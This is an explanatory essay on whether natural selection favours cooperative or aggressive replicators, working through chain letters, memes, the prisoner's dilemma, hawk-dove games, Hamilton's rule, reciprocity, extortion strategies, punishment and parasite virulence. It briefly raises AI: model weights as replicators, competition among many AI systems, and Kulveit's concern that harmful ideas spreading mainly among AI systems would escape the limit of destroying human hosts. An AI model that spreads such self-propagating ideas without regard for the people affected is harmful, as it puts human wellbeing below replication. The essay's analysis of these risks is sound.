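# Whether evolution favours cooperative or aggressive replicators, and what follows for AI and human societies

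## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection is the process by which some variants of a thing become more common than others because they leave more copies. Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it doesn't require life, and writers since the 1970s have applied it to ideas, computer programs and, more recently, AI systems. Biologists and philosophers have disagreed for well over a century about whether the variants that tend to spread are those that cooperate with others around them or those that get ahead by doing harm. Part of the difficulty is that "fit" and "selfish" have technical meanings in evolutionary theory that are very different from their everyday ones.

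### A letter with a threat in it

In 1959 someone in Bloomsbury, New Jersey, mailed a letter to a doctor in Michigan. It promised good luck within four days and asked the reader to send twenty copies to friends within 96 hours. It also said that a General Walsh had failed to pass on his copy and had died six days after receiving it. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998), a study of more than 900 dated letters, identifies the general's death and the demand for twenty copies as the features that set this letter apart from related ones, which had asked for five. VanArsdale reasons that at least one of the twenty recipients will probably have some good luck soon afterwards, and that person may then take the general's death as a warning.

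The letter spread, and around 1973 people began putting it on the same page as a second letter, apparently from South America, about a man who won a lottery after having his secretary send out the copies. In 1979 somebody added a postscript ending "It Works" to one copy of the combined letter. Within a few years, by VanArsdale's account, the descendants of that copy had replaced the millions of similar letters in circulation. The dated letters document this replacement, but his explanations of why one wording beat another are informed guesses.

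Hardly anyone gained from chain letters. Recipients paid for postage and photocopies, some were presumably frightened, and the luck the letters promised was imaginary. VanArsdale writes that chain letters are "designed" (his quotation marks) to replicate, not to help people.

### What natural selection needs

The geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1970 paper "The Units of Selection" gives the standard conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents in the features that affect reproduction (heredity). Members with some features must leave more offspring than members with others (differential reproduction). When all three conditions hold, features that help their bearers reproduce become more common. The conditions are not specific to genes, so people can try applying them to culture.

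Chain letters pass the test unusually well. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, compared 33 versions of the threatening letter from 1980 to 1995. The letters varied widely, with 15 different titles and 23 names for one office employee in the story. To study descent, they measured how much text each pair of letters shared, using the fact that two similar letters compress into a much smaller file together than separately. They then built a family tree from these measurements, and letters with the same peculiarity were nearly always grouped together. Some errors came in matched pairs. In the older letters General Welsh "lost his life" and had received some money before "his death". In a later branch Gene Welch "lost his wife" and the money came before "her death", which keeps the story consistent. Odd names and sums of money changed from copy to copy, while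 the parts a letter needed to keep circulating did not change. The success of the 1979 postscript is an example of differential reproduction.

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, with variation that carries over into the copies. Genes and chain letters are replicators, and a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, can be one too. Fitness is the rate at which a replicator leaves copies compared with its rivals, so a fit replicator need not be strong, healthy or well made.

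The zoologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for an idea or practice that spreads when people learn it from one another. The psychologist Susan Blackmore argues in *The meme's eye view* that memes meet the conditions for selection because people imitate them, alter them by misremembering or combining them, and come across far more of them than they can remember or pass on. The criticisms of this view that she lists in *Gene and Meme* include the objections that nobody can specify the units and that people design new ideas intelligently, whereas genetic mutation is random.

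The complaint about design is weaker than it seems, because Lewontin's conditions do not restrict where variation comes from. VanArsdale found that most successful changes to chain letters began as deliberate ones, though the writers had often not foreseen why the changes would work. The heredity condition is harder for culture to meet. Shuler (2021), in *Deleterious behaviorally transmitted traits in equilibrium*, quotes the anthropologist Scott Atran's conclusion that faithful copying is the exception in culture. A photocopied letter is almost identical to the original, but each person rebuilds a political opinion from half-remembered conversations, so evolutionary arguments about opinions deserve less trust.

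Replicators also differ in how they pass between hosts. Vertical transmission runs from parent to offspring, while horizontal transmission runs between unrelated hosts, as with a cold. In animals like us, genes pass almost entirely vertically, whereas memes use both routes, as the website Frozen Evolution explains in *Memes can spread much more efficiently in the population than genes*. The route determines how much a replicator's success depends on its host's. A gene that passes only from parent to child does badly if its carriers have no children, but a meme that passes between strangers can still spread. Francis Heylighen (1994), in *Competition between Memes and Genes*, gives the example of priestly celibacy, which keeps a priest from passing on his genes but may leave him more time to spread the religion, including the rule of celibacy.

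### Fitness, motives and goodness

Cooperation, in the evolutionary sense, is behaviour that benefits others, usually at some disadvantage to the one who does it. In one drastic case, the single-celled amoebas of a slime mould gather into a slug when food runs out, crawl towards heat and light, and turn into a stalk with spores at the top. About a fifth of them die to form the stalk, according to *The philosophy of social evolution*, on the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis website. An aggressive replicator, by contrast, spreads copies of itself by harming or exploiting its hosts, its rivals or its group, as a chain letter does in a mild way.

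None of this involves motives. Amoebas have none, and in creatures that have them, motive and evolutionary effect can differ. A mother who loves her child for its own sake is not selfish in the ordinary sense, but a biologist may classify her care as selfish because it spreads copies of her genes. A mercenary who dies defending someone else's city may have cared only about his pay, but in evolutionary terms he has given up his own reproduction for the benefit of other people's. So a proof that selection favours selfish replicators would not show that it favours nasty people, and the existence of kind people would not refute such a proof.

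People make the same slip with memes. Blackmore once warned an audience that technological memes are selfish replicators that use people to gather resources for more machines. The blog Neuroanthropology, in *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008), objected that she had turned ideas into things and then given them a personality with drives and desires. That is a fair objection to her phrasing, but her underlying point can be restated as a claim about which variants leave more copies, without attributing desires to memes.

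Whether selection favours something is also a separate question from whether it is good. The biologist Thomas Huxley complained in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics" that "fittest" sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest organisms left might be lichens and microscopic algae, and no one would call that an improvement. It is just as easy to assume, wrongly, that whatever spreads must be bad. *Memes and Tremes*, the Royal Society of Victoria's account of Blackmore's ideas, notes that some memes do well because they are true, beautiful or useful. Others rely on threats and promises, so a meme's wide circulation is poor evidence either way about its merit.

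### Why defection spreads among strangers

The usual starting point for thinking about cooperation is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In the one-shot version two players meet once and never again. Each can cooperate, which costs that player 1 and gives the other player 3, or defect, which costs nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the player named on the left are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
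|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. This creates a dilemma, because two players who both defect get nothing, while two who both cooperate get 2 each.

For evolution to run into the same problem, nobody has to reason about it. Suppose that individuals inherit one behaviour or the other, that higher payoffs mean more offspring, and that partners meet at random. Call the share of cooperators in the population *x*. Everyone then has the same chance, *x*, of meeting a cooperator, so the average payoffs are

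cooperators: 3*x* − 1  
defectors: 3*x*

With 90% cooperators, a cooperator's payoff is 1.7 and a defector's is 2.7. With 10%, the payoffs are −0.7 and 0.3. The gap is always 1, so defectors always leave more offspring and their share keeps rising. Selection favours the type with the higher payoff at every step, but the population's average payoff is 2*x*, where *x* is the share of cooperators, so it falls from 1.8 to 0.2 as cooperators shrink from 90% to 10%, and reaches zero when they disappear.

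In the replicator equation, the standard equation for this process, the rate of change of *x* is *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference in payoff. Here the difference is −1, so the rate is −*x*(1 − *x*). The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore falls by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. A population with 99 cooperators for every defector becomes one with 99 defectors for every cooperator in roughly nine units.

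Whether cooperators do worse than defectors depends heavily on whether partners meet at random. If cooperators mostly met one another, most of the benefits they provide would go to other cooperators, and they could do better than defectors.

### The long argument between two views

Huxley's lecture is the classic statement of the pessimistic view. He held that the struggle for existence rewards ruthless self-assertion, and that ethical progress means fighting that process rather than imitating it. Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, took the other side in *Mutual Aid* (1902), which grew out of his replies to an earlier essay by Huxley. As a young man he had travelled in Siberia expecting to see animals of the same species fighting over scarce food, but mostly he saw them coping with the weather, often together. He concluded that the species whose members help one another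 most tend to be the most numerous and the most secure. He did not deny that competition exists, and his subtitle calls mutual aid "a factor of evolution", one among others.

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins moved the argument to the level of genes, treating them as the things that selection preserves and bodies as their vehicles. He used this view to explain much of animal cooperation, since a gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives who also carry it. His advice was still close to Huxley's. He said that people who want a generous society should teach generosity, because biology will not supply much of it. The journalist Robert Wright gave a modern version of the hopeful view in *Nonzero* (2000). He argued that life and human history both tend towards larger networks of "non-zero-sum" interactions, in which both sides can gain, because those who find such gains outcompete those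 who miss them.

Beren Millidge (2026) gives a recent version in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk about futures with many competing AI systems. He says that competition "naturally creates cooperation". He argues that a group that works together beats individuals who fight one another, so we should expect hard competition to produce kindness, loyalty and even anger at cheats. He also points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean without one type displacing all the others. The plankton show that competition can preserve variety, but they are weak evidence that it produces cooperation, because many species can coexist while eating one another.

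The argument from groups is better, but Millidge says it holds only under certain conditions. Power must be roughly equal, so that a coalition can restrain a bully, and agents must meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. He agrees that defecting is always the right move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. All this puts him closer to Huxley than his slogan suggests. The remaining dispute is over how often those conditions arise by themselves and whether they last.

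### Three claims to test

The pessimists' most modest claim, and the easiest to defend, is that selection does not reliably produce benevolent results. A single chain letter supports this claim by showing that a successful replicator can be useless or harmful, but it doesn't show how common such replicators are. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* makes the stronger claim that humanity's coordination failures stem from a process that rewards immediate survival and reproduction over long-term, global outcomes.

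A bolder claim is that when ideas copy faster, aggressive ones can dominate for a time. It has no single classic statement, and people who make it combine points from several writers. Heylighen observes that a meme can pass between people within hours while a gene needs a generation, and he expects memes to win wherever the two conflict. Frozen Evolution adds that genetic defences come too late. Natural selection will not rid humanity of smoking by removing the people who enjoy it, because habits change far faster than genes do. Shuler, in a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, derives that a harmful practice takes hold if it wins new hosts faster than it destroys the ones it has, so a practice that each year converts ten people for every hundred followers and kills five will grow.

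The computer model in Bull, Holland and Blackmore's *On Meme-Gene Coevolution* (2000) supports the same conclusion. It has two populations, memes and genes, and changes in one alter which variants are fit in the other. Once the memes evolved about ten times as fast as the genes, the genes effectively stopped improving. However, the model doesn't include aggression. The fitness values are random numbers, and the genes stop improving only because their surroundings change before they can adapt.

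These writers say more about dominance than about its being temporary, and Heylighen expects memes to beat genes in the long run, so the "for a time" part needs other support. One reason to expect a limit is that a replicator that ruins its hosts may die out with them. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit recalls Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman who in 1856 had a vision that the ancestors would return and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, some 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out. A reader pointed out in reply that the Xhosa recovered and now number more than nine million. Kulveit worries that this natural limit would fail for ideas that spread mainly among AI systems, since such ideas would no longer need living humans to carry them.

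The remaining claim is that lasting cooperation needs particular supports. The prisoner's dilemma offers initial support for this claim, because cooperators die out among strangers who meet at random and never meet again. Wherever cooperation has lasted, something must be breaking those assumptions, whether kinship, memory, punishment or a shared fate. Living in a group is not enough. Heylighen, in *Memetic Scenarios for Evolving Cooperation*, notes that the more selfish members of a cooperating group stand to gain most from everyone else's efforts, though he thinks shared ideas can partly offset this. Millidge would accept most of that list and add that competition builds the supports unaided, since groups without them lose. A pessimist replies that selection can also erode the supports it built, as soon as members gain more from cheating than from the group's success.

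## When selection favours cooperation in mathematical models

Selection favours defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because partners meet at random and never meet again. Theorists have spent more than fifty years studying what happens when those assumptions change. Their models are useful for finding out which conditions cooperation depends on, but they leave out most of what matters about any real animal or society, so they are little help in estimating how common cooperation is.

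### Fighting over a prize

Males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack a rival who turns his unprotected side. Biologists used to explain this restraint by saying all-out fighting would be bad for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether restraint could instead benefit the individual animal. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can beat once nearly all of a population follows it.

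Maynard Smith and Price simulated thousands of contests between five strategies, with 60 points for winning and a loss of 100 for a serious injury. Hawk, which always fights as dangerously as it can, was not stable, because in a population of Hawks each one averaged −19.5 per contest, while a Mouse, which runs away from any dangerous attack, averaged 19.5. The stable strategy was Retaliator, which fights gently unless its opponent attacks dangerously. Maynard Smith and Price point out that if weapons were deadlier, so that a single dangerous attack caused serious injury 90% of the time rather than the 10% they assumed, striking first would be advantageous and Hawk would become stable.

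The simpler game that people now call hawk–dove comes from Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Two animals want the same prize. A hawk fights until its opponent retreats or one of them is hurt. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 10, both measured in offspring. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning or getting hurt, and two doves each have an even chance of getting the prize, so the average payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

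| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (4 − 10)/2 = −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 4/2 = 2 |

If *p* is the share of hawks, a hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and a dove averages 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.4. With fewer hawks than that, hawks do better than doves and increase. With more, they meet each other too often and decrease. So the population settles at 40% hawks, which is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury.

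At that point both types average 1.2. A population of only doves would average 2, but it can't last, because a lone hawk among doves gets 4. Although selection favours the type with the higher payoff at every step, the average payoff ends up 40% lower than it would be with only doves.

If the prize doubles to 8, the share of hawks rises to 80% and the average payoff falls to 0.8, so everyone does worse even though there is more to win. If the harm from injury doubles to 20 instead, the share of hawks falls to 20% and the average payoff rises to 1.6.

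Animals can also avoid the losses if they can see some difference between them, such as who arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker show that "attack if you were first, retreat if you were second" is then stable. Nobody gets hurt, each animal wins half its contests, and the average payoff returns to 2. But the opposite rule, under which the latecomer always wins, is also stable. Selection in this model can therefore settle on a peaceful convention that need not be fair or sensible.

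### Who meets whom

The prisoner's dilemma needs a different remedy, because a defector does better whatever the partner does. One remedy is assortment, in which cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance.

Take the game from before, in which cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and gives the partner 3. Suppose that with probability *r* an individual's partner is certain to be of its own type, and that otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The difference is *r*. Cooperators therefore receive 3*r* more than defectors on average and pay 1 more, so they increase if 3*r* is greater than 1. For any benefit *b* and cost *c*, the condition is

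*rb* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. He had relatives in mind, and *r* usually stands for relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. But the derivation doesn't depend on kinship, so the same rule applies if cooperators find each other by living close together or by refusing to deal with cheats.

George Price, of the 1973 paper on animal fights, also found an equation that makes it possible to split selection into parts. If *w* is an individual's fitness and *z* is the amount of some trait it has, then

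average *w* × change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between parents and their offspring. *w* and *z* can also describe groups. The covariance then measures whether groups with more cooperators grow faster, and the last term includes any change in the trait within each group.

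The simplest groups are the pairs in the game above. A pair of cooperators averages 2 each, a mixed pair averages 1 and a pair of defectors averages 0, so selection between pairs favours cooperation. Within a mixed pair the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3, so selection within pairs favours defection. How strong each effect is depends on how many pairs are mixed, and *r* determines that. Leaving out a factor of *x*(1 − *x*) that all of them share, the contributions to the growth of cooperation are:

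| | For any *b* and *c* | With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection between pairs | (*b* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/2 | 1 + *r* |
| Selection within pairs | −(*b* + *c*)(1 − *r*)/2 | −2(1 − *r*) |
| Total | *rb* − *c* | 3*r* − 1 |

With random partners (*r* = 0), the two effects are 1 and −2, and cooperators decline. With partners as closely related as siblings (*r* = 1/2), they are 1.5 and −1, and cooperators spread even though they still do worse than the defector in every mixed pair.

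The total is Hamilton's rule again. In a case like this one, kin selection and group selection are different ways of adding up the same offspring, although biologists have argued for decades about which of them explains cooperation. The Price equation is true by definition, so it can show which effects must outweigh which for cooperation to evolve, but not that cooperation did evolve in any particular species.

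### Nowak's five conditions

Assortment by relatedness is one of five mechanisms that the mathematician Martin Nowak compared. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, starts from the same game and gives a condition for each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: people help relatives | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is relatedness | Relatedness above 1/3, so siblings qualify and cousins don't |
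| Direct reciprocity: the same two players meet again | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of another round | Chance of another round above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity: people help those with a good reputation | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | Reputation known more than 1/3 of the time |
| Network reciprocity: people interact only with neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours |
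| Group selection: groups of cooperators grow and split faster | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* the number of groups | If groups hold up to 10, more than 5 groups |

The five conditions in the table don't all guarantee the same thing. With kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection, cooperators can spread from any starting point once the condition holds. With direct and indirect reciprocity, the condition only guarantees that defectors can't take over a population that already cooperates.

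The difference matters a great deal when cooperators are rare. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9, so that pairs play ten rounds on average. Some players are reciprocators, who cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Two reciprocators get about 20 each over the game. A reciprocator who meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the defector gains 3. If the share of reciprocators is *x*, reciprocators average 21*x* − 1 and defectors average 3*x*, so reciprocators do better only if they make up more than 1/18 of the population. Below that share they die out, even though 0.9 is far above the 1/3 that the rule requires.

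The other rules also depend on specific assumptions. The group-selection rule comes from *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006), which models groups that split in two when they get too big. The rule holds only when payoffs have a small effect on reproduction and splitting is rare. The network rule is more sensitive to its assumptions, especially about how individuals are replaced. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues derived it in 2006 by assuming that when an individual dies, its neighbours compete for the empty place. They found that selection never favours cooperators if an individual instead reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. In that case, the neighbours a cooperator helps are also its closest competitors.

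### Tit-for-tat and its critics

Direct reciprocity became famous through two computer tournaments. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Axelrod received fourteen programs and added one that moved at random. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited people to do better in a second tournament. He received sixty-two entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

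Tit-for-tat won the tournament without outscoring its opponent in any single match, because a program that defects only in reply to a defection can at best draw level. But it quickly reached mutual cooperation with every program that would cooperate, and it lost very little to the rest. Exploitative programs did well against opponents that didn't retaliate, but got stuck in long runs of mutual defection with each other. Tit-for-tat's success therefore depended on which other programs entered, and it would have come last if all the others had always defected.

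Axelrod went on to argue that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if players care enough about future rounds. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that neither tit-for-tat nor any other fixed rule can be. For example, in a population that plays tit-for-tat, everyone cooperates all the time. A more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would behave the same way and do just as well, so selection can't remove it.

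Suppose a third type appears, which defects in the first round and plays tit-for-tat from then on. It and a tit-for-tat player retaliate against each other in alternate rounds forever. In the game where cooperating takes 1 from the cooperator and gives 3 to the partner, the tit-for-tat player earns about 1 per round. The forgiving player ignores the first defection, and the two then cooperate, earning nearly 2 each per round. The forgiving type therefore does better than tit-for-tat and can replace it. Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that, when the future matters enough, some combination of newcomers can replace any fixed rule in this way.

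The instability can also end cooperation. While nobody defects, players who cooperate unconditionally do as well as tit-for-tat players, so they may become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit them. Similarly, in Maynard Smith and Price's earlier simulation, Mouse did exactly as well as Retaliator in a population of Retaliators, but if Mice rose above 7%, a more aggressive type that launched occasional test attacks would take over.

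Part of the disagreement with Axelrod is about definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* attributes to him a definition of collective stability under which a strategy is stable if no invader does better against it than it does against itself, which allows ties. Maynard Smith's definition adds that if an invader ties, the resident strategy must do better against the invader than the invader does against itself. Robert Boyd himself qualified the result two years later, showing in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a fixed rule can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake. Mistakes break the ties because every rule eventually has to respond to a defection, which reveals the differences between rules. But the stable rules include always defecting as well as a modified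 tit-for-tat, so this kind of stability doesn't favour cooperation in particular.

*The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1997) offers a better defence of Axelrod. It concludes that part of his evolutionary story is false, but that cooperators who retaliate can hold their position with a smaller share of the population than any other strategy needs. This makes cooperation easier to reach and keep than defection in these models, though not certain.

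Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they go on punishing each other until another accident stops them. One solution is to forgive some defections at random. Another is win-stay, lose-shift, in which players repeat their last move if it went well and switch if it didn't. After an accidental defection, two players using this rule both defect once and then go back to cooperating. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported that the rule did better than tit-for-tat in long simulations with mutation and selection.

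### Extortion and generosity

For about thirty years most people assumed that no simple rule could force an opponent in the repeated dilemma to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that such rules exist. Their extortionate player looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a certain probability. With Axelrod's payoffs, one version uses these probabilities:

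| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection score of 1 is three times the opponent's gain. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which gives it about 1.91 per round and the extortioner about 3.73, whereas both would get 3 under mutual cooperation. An opponent who resists by defecting scores less than 1.91. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same mathematical family, but with a multiple of 1 instead of 3, so it enforces equal scores.

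In the title, "any evolutionary opponent" means a single opponent who keeps adjusting to improve their own score, not an evolving population. In a population, successful strategies become common and then have to play against copies of themselves. If two extortioners each try to gain three times as much as the other, both can succeed only if both gain nothing, so they end up defecting.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how generous strategies, which do the reverse of extortion, fare in populations. In their simulations, cooperating had a cost of 1 and gave the other player a benefit of 3, so two generous players cooperate and get 2 each per round. When an opponent defects, both scores fall, and the generous player's falls further.

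Generous players take over in all but very small populations, even though they score less than their opponent whenever the two scores differ. In simulated populations of 100, evolution that started from extortion moved to generosity. When mutation could produce any strategy based on the last round, larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

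The successful strategies are generous only up to a point. For strategies of the kind that Press and Dyson's mathematics covers, Stewart and Plotkin prove that in a population of *N* players, no other strategy has a selective advantage in replacing a generous one if the opponent's loss is at least a fraction (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) of the generous player's loss. With 100 players, this fraction is about 0.51. If an opponent's defections lower the generous player's score from 2 to 1, the opponent's own score must fall from 2 to about 1.49 or less. The opponent still outscores the generous player, but gets less than it would have by cooperating.

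Population size matters because success is relative to the rest of the population. With only two players, each succeeds by doing better than the other, so harming a rival is as good as helping oneself. The required fraction is then 1, which leaves no room for generosity. In a large population, a player gains almost nothing by harming one opponent, because everybody else is a competitor too. Stewart and Plotkin found that in very small populations, extortioners were common and generous players almost absent.

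This is probably the most encouraging result in the theory of repeated games, but it assumes that the same pairs play indefinitely and that the payoffs never change. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), Stewart and Plotkin let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies, so that players could evolve to give larger benefits by giving up more of their own payoff. Cooperation then collapsed, and average payoffs could fall even as the possible reward for mutual cooperation rose.

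### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

Reciprocity works badly in large groups. If one person in a group of twenty cheats and the others stop cooperating in response, they hurt one another as much as they hurt the cheat. If they can punish individuals, they can hurt the cheat alone. Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled such punishment in a 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

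In a simplified version with made-up numbers, twenty people share a norm, and following it lowers a person's payoff by 1. If somebody breaks it, each of the other nineteen punishes them, which lowers the offender's payoff by 0.5 and the punisher's by 0.1. The offender gains 1 by breaking the norm but loses 9.5 through punishment, so people follow it.

This leaves the question of why anyone would punish, since punishing lowers their own payoff and they could leave it to the other eighteen. Boyd and Richerson's answer is that the group also punishes people who fail to punish. Someone who saves 0.1 by not punishing then loses up to 9.5. When almost everyone follows the norm, offences are rare, so being ready to punish lowers a person's payoff very little.

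These calculations don't depend on what the norm does, so a norm that did nobody any good would be just as stable as one of sharing food. Boyd and Richerson's examples of norms that punishment could sustain include wearing a tie and eating the brains of dead relatives. A norm can even remain stable when it harms everyone who follows it, as long as the punishment for breaking it is worse.

The result applies to norms that are already common and doesn't explain how they get started. In the example, a single punisher among nineteen people who ignore the norm would lose 1.9 by punishing them all and would probably gain nothing in return. Boyd and Richerson found that punishers can still increase when a punisher gains more from everyone's cooperation than they lose by forcing everyone to cooperate, but this gets harder as groups get larger. Nowak doubts that punishment is a separate mechanism,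 because the models of it he knew of relied on reputation, networks or group selection to get started.

### What the two slogans assume

Heylighen (1992) claims in *Evolution, Selfishness and Cooperation* that replicators under natural selection are "intrinsically selfish". He argues that because resources are limited, anyone who helps a competitor leaves less for their own offspring. They may even benefit from attacking the competitor, if the effort and risk are low enough.

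The slogan is true by definition if "selfish" has its technical sense, which covers even a mother's care for her child, and it is then compatible with any amount of cooperation between animals. As a claim about behaviour, it holds only if the recipient of help competes for a fixed stock of resources, is no more likely than anyone else to carry the same replicator, and never returns the favour. Heylighen accepts that the stock isn't always fixed. Wolves hunting as a pack, for example, can kill a moose, which provides more food than the rabbit a wolf can catch alone.

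His better argument is that long-term cooperation can't evolve until short-term cooperation has succeeded, because evolution proceeds by small steps. The 1/18 threshold for reciprocators seems to support him, since a new mutant starts out far rarer than that. But the threshold assumes random meetings. In the same ten-round game, even extremely rare reciprocators spread if more than 1 in 21 of their partners are also reciprocators. Family groups could easily provide that much assortment.

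By contrast, *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) proposes a "cooperative evolutionary pressure" that acts on living things, societies and AIs. Vallstrom imagines four equally able foragers. One finds plenty of food and shares it with a companion who found none. Later their luck reverses, the companion returns the favour, and both survive. Another forager finds plenty and doesn't share. Her companion starves, so nobody is left to help her when her own luck runs out.

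In this story, each forager has a companion who behaves as she does, whether she shares or keeps everything. If sharers were paired with non-sharers, the non-sharer would survive her bad season on the sharer's food, and the sharer would starve in her own. The cooperation in the story therefore comes from assortment, the pairing of like with like.

Vallstrom's point about diminishing returns is sound but limited. Food is worth much more to someone who is starving than to someone who has eaten, so the benefit of sharing it is large compared with the cost, which makes all five of Nowak's conditions easier to meet. They still have to be met, though, because when strangers meet once at random, cooperators lose out to defectors however large the benefit to the other person.

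Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, individuals may cooperate only within their own group. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, the number of groups stays fixed, so whenever a group of cooperators grows and splits, another group disappears.

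## What faster copying changes in the models

If everyone in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma reproduced twice as fast, defectors would take over in half the time and nothing else would change. Speed matters more when two processes run at different rates, for example when an idea reaches new people faster than its followers discover it harms them. The best-developed models of this kind come from the study of disease, where a parasite that spreads quickly often shortens the life of the host it depends on.

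### The fast spreader and the frugal one

Virulence is the harm a replicator does to its host, and models of disease usually measure it as the extra death rate that infection causes. Most of them assume a trade-off, in which a parasite that exploits its host more heavily infects more new hosts but kills its current one sooner. In 1994 the biologists Richard Lenski and Robert May pointed out that the best compromise is different early in an epidemic and late in one. Bull and Ebert (2008), in *Invasion thresholds and the evolution of nonequilibrium virulence*, restate the argument with a simple equation. In slightly different notation, the number of hosts carrying a parasite grows at the rate

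β*S* − μ

Here *S* is the share of hosts that are uninfected, β is the rate at which a carrier would infect others if none were already infected, and μ is the rate at which infections end, through death or recovery.

The following example uses made-up numbers for two types of parasite:

| | Mild type | Aggressive type |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| μ | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Growth rate when nearly everyone is uninfected | 0.15 | 0.25 |
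| Growth rate when half are uninfected | 0.05 | 0 |
| Smallest share of uninfected hosts it can persist on | 25% | 50% |

The two growth rates are equal when 0.2*S* − 0.05 = 0.5*S* − 0.25, which gives *S* = 2/3. The aggressive type grows faster above that share, and the mild type grows faster below it.

Suppose each type starts with 0.1% of the hosts, no host carries both, and a new uninfected host replaces each one that is lost. In a step-by-step calculation, the share of uninfected hosts falls to 2/3 at about time 27, when the aggressive type has nearly eight times as many hosts as the mild one. The aggressive type peaks at about 41% of all hosts around time 40. The mild type overtakes it at about time 68, so results up to time 30 alone would wrongly suggest that aggression wins. By time 100, the mild type has about 64% of hosts and the aggressive type about 4%.

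The mild type wins in the end because it keeps spreading until only 25% of hosts are uninfected, while the aggressive type shrinks whenever fewer than 50% are. *A competitive exclusion principle for pathogen virulence* (Bremermann and Thieme, 1989) proves more generally that, among any number of strains, only those with the highest basic reproductive rate survive. This rate is the number of new infections one carrier causes when everyone else is uninfected. In the example it is β/μ, which is 4 for the mild type and 2 for the aggressive one.

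Their proof describes the long run. Day and Proulx (2004), in *A General Theory for the Evolutionary Dynamics of Virulence*, wanted to predict what happens on the way there. In the simplest version of their model,

change in average virulence = *q* × (*S* × extra transmission − 1)

"Extra transmission" is the increase in β that a strain gets for one more unit of virulence. The −1 accounts for that unit also making the strain lose its hosts faster. In the example, moving from the mild type to the aggressive one adds 0.3 to β and 0.2 to μ, so each unit of virulence adds 1.5 to transmission. The added virulence benefits the strain only while 1.5*S* is greater than 1, which gives the same crossover of 2/3.

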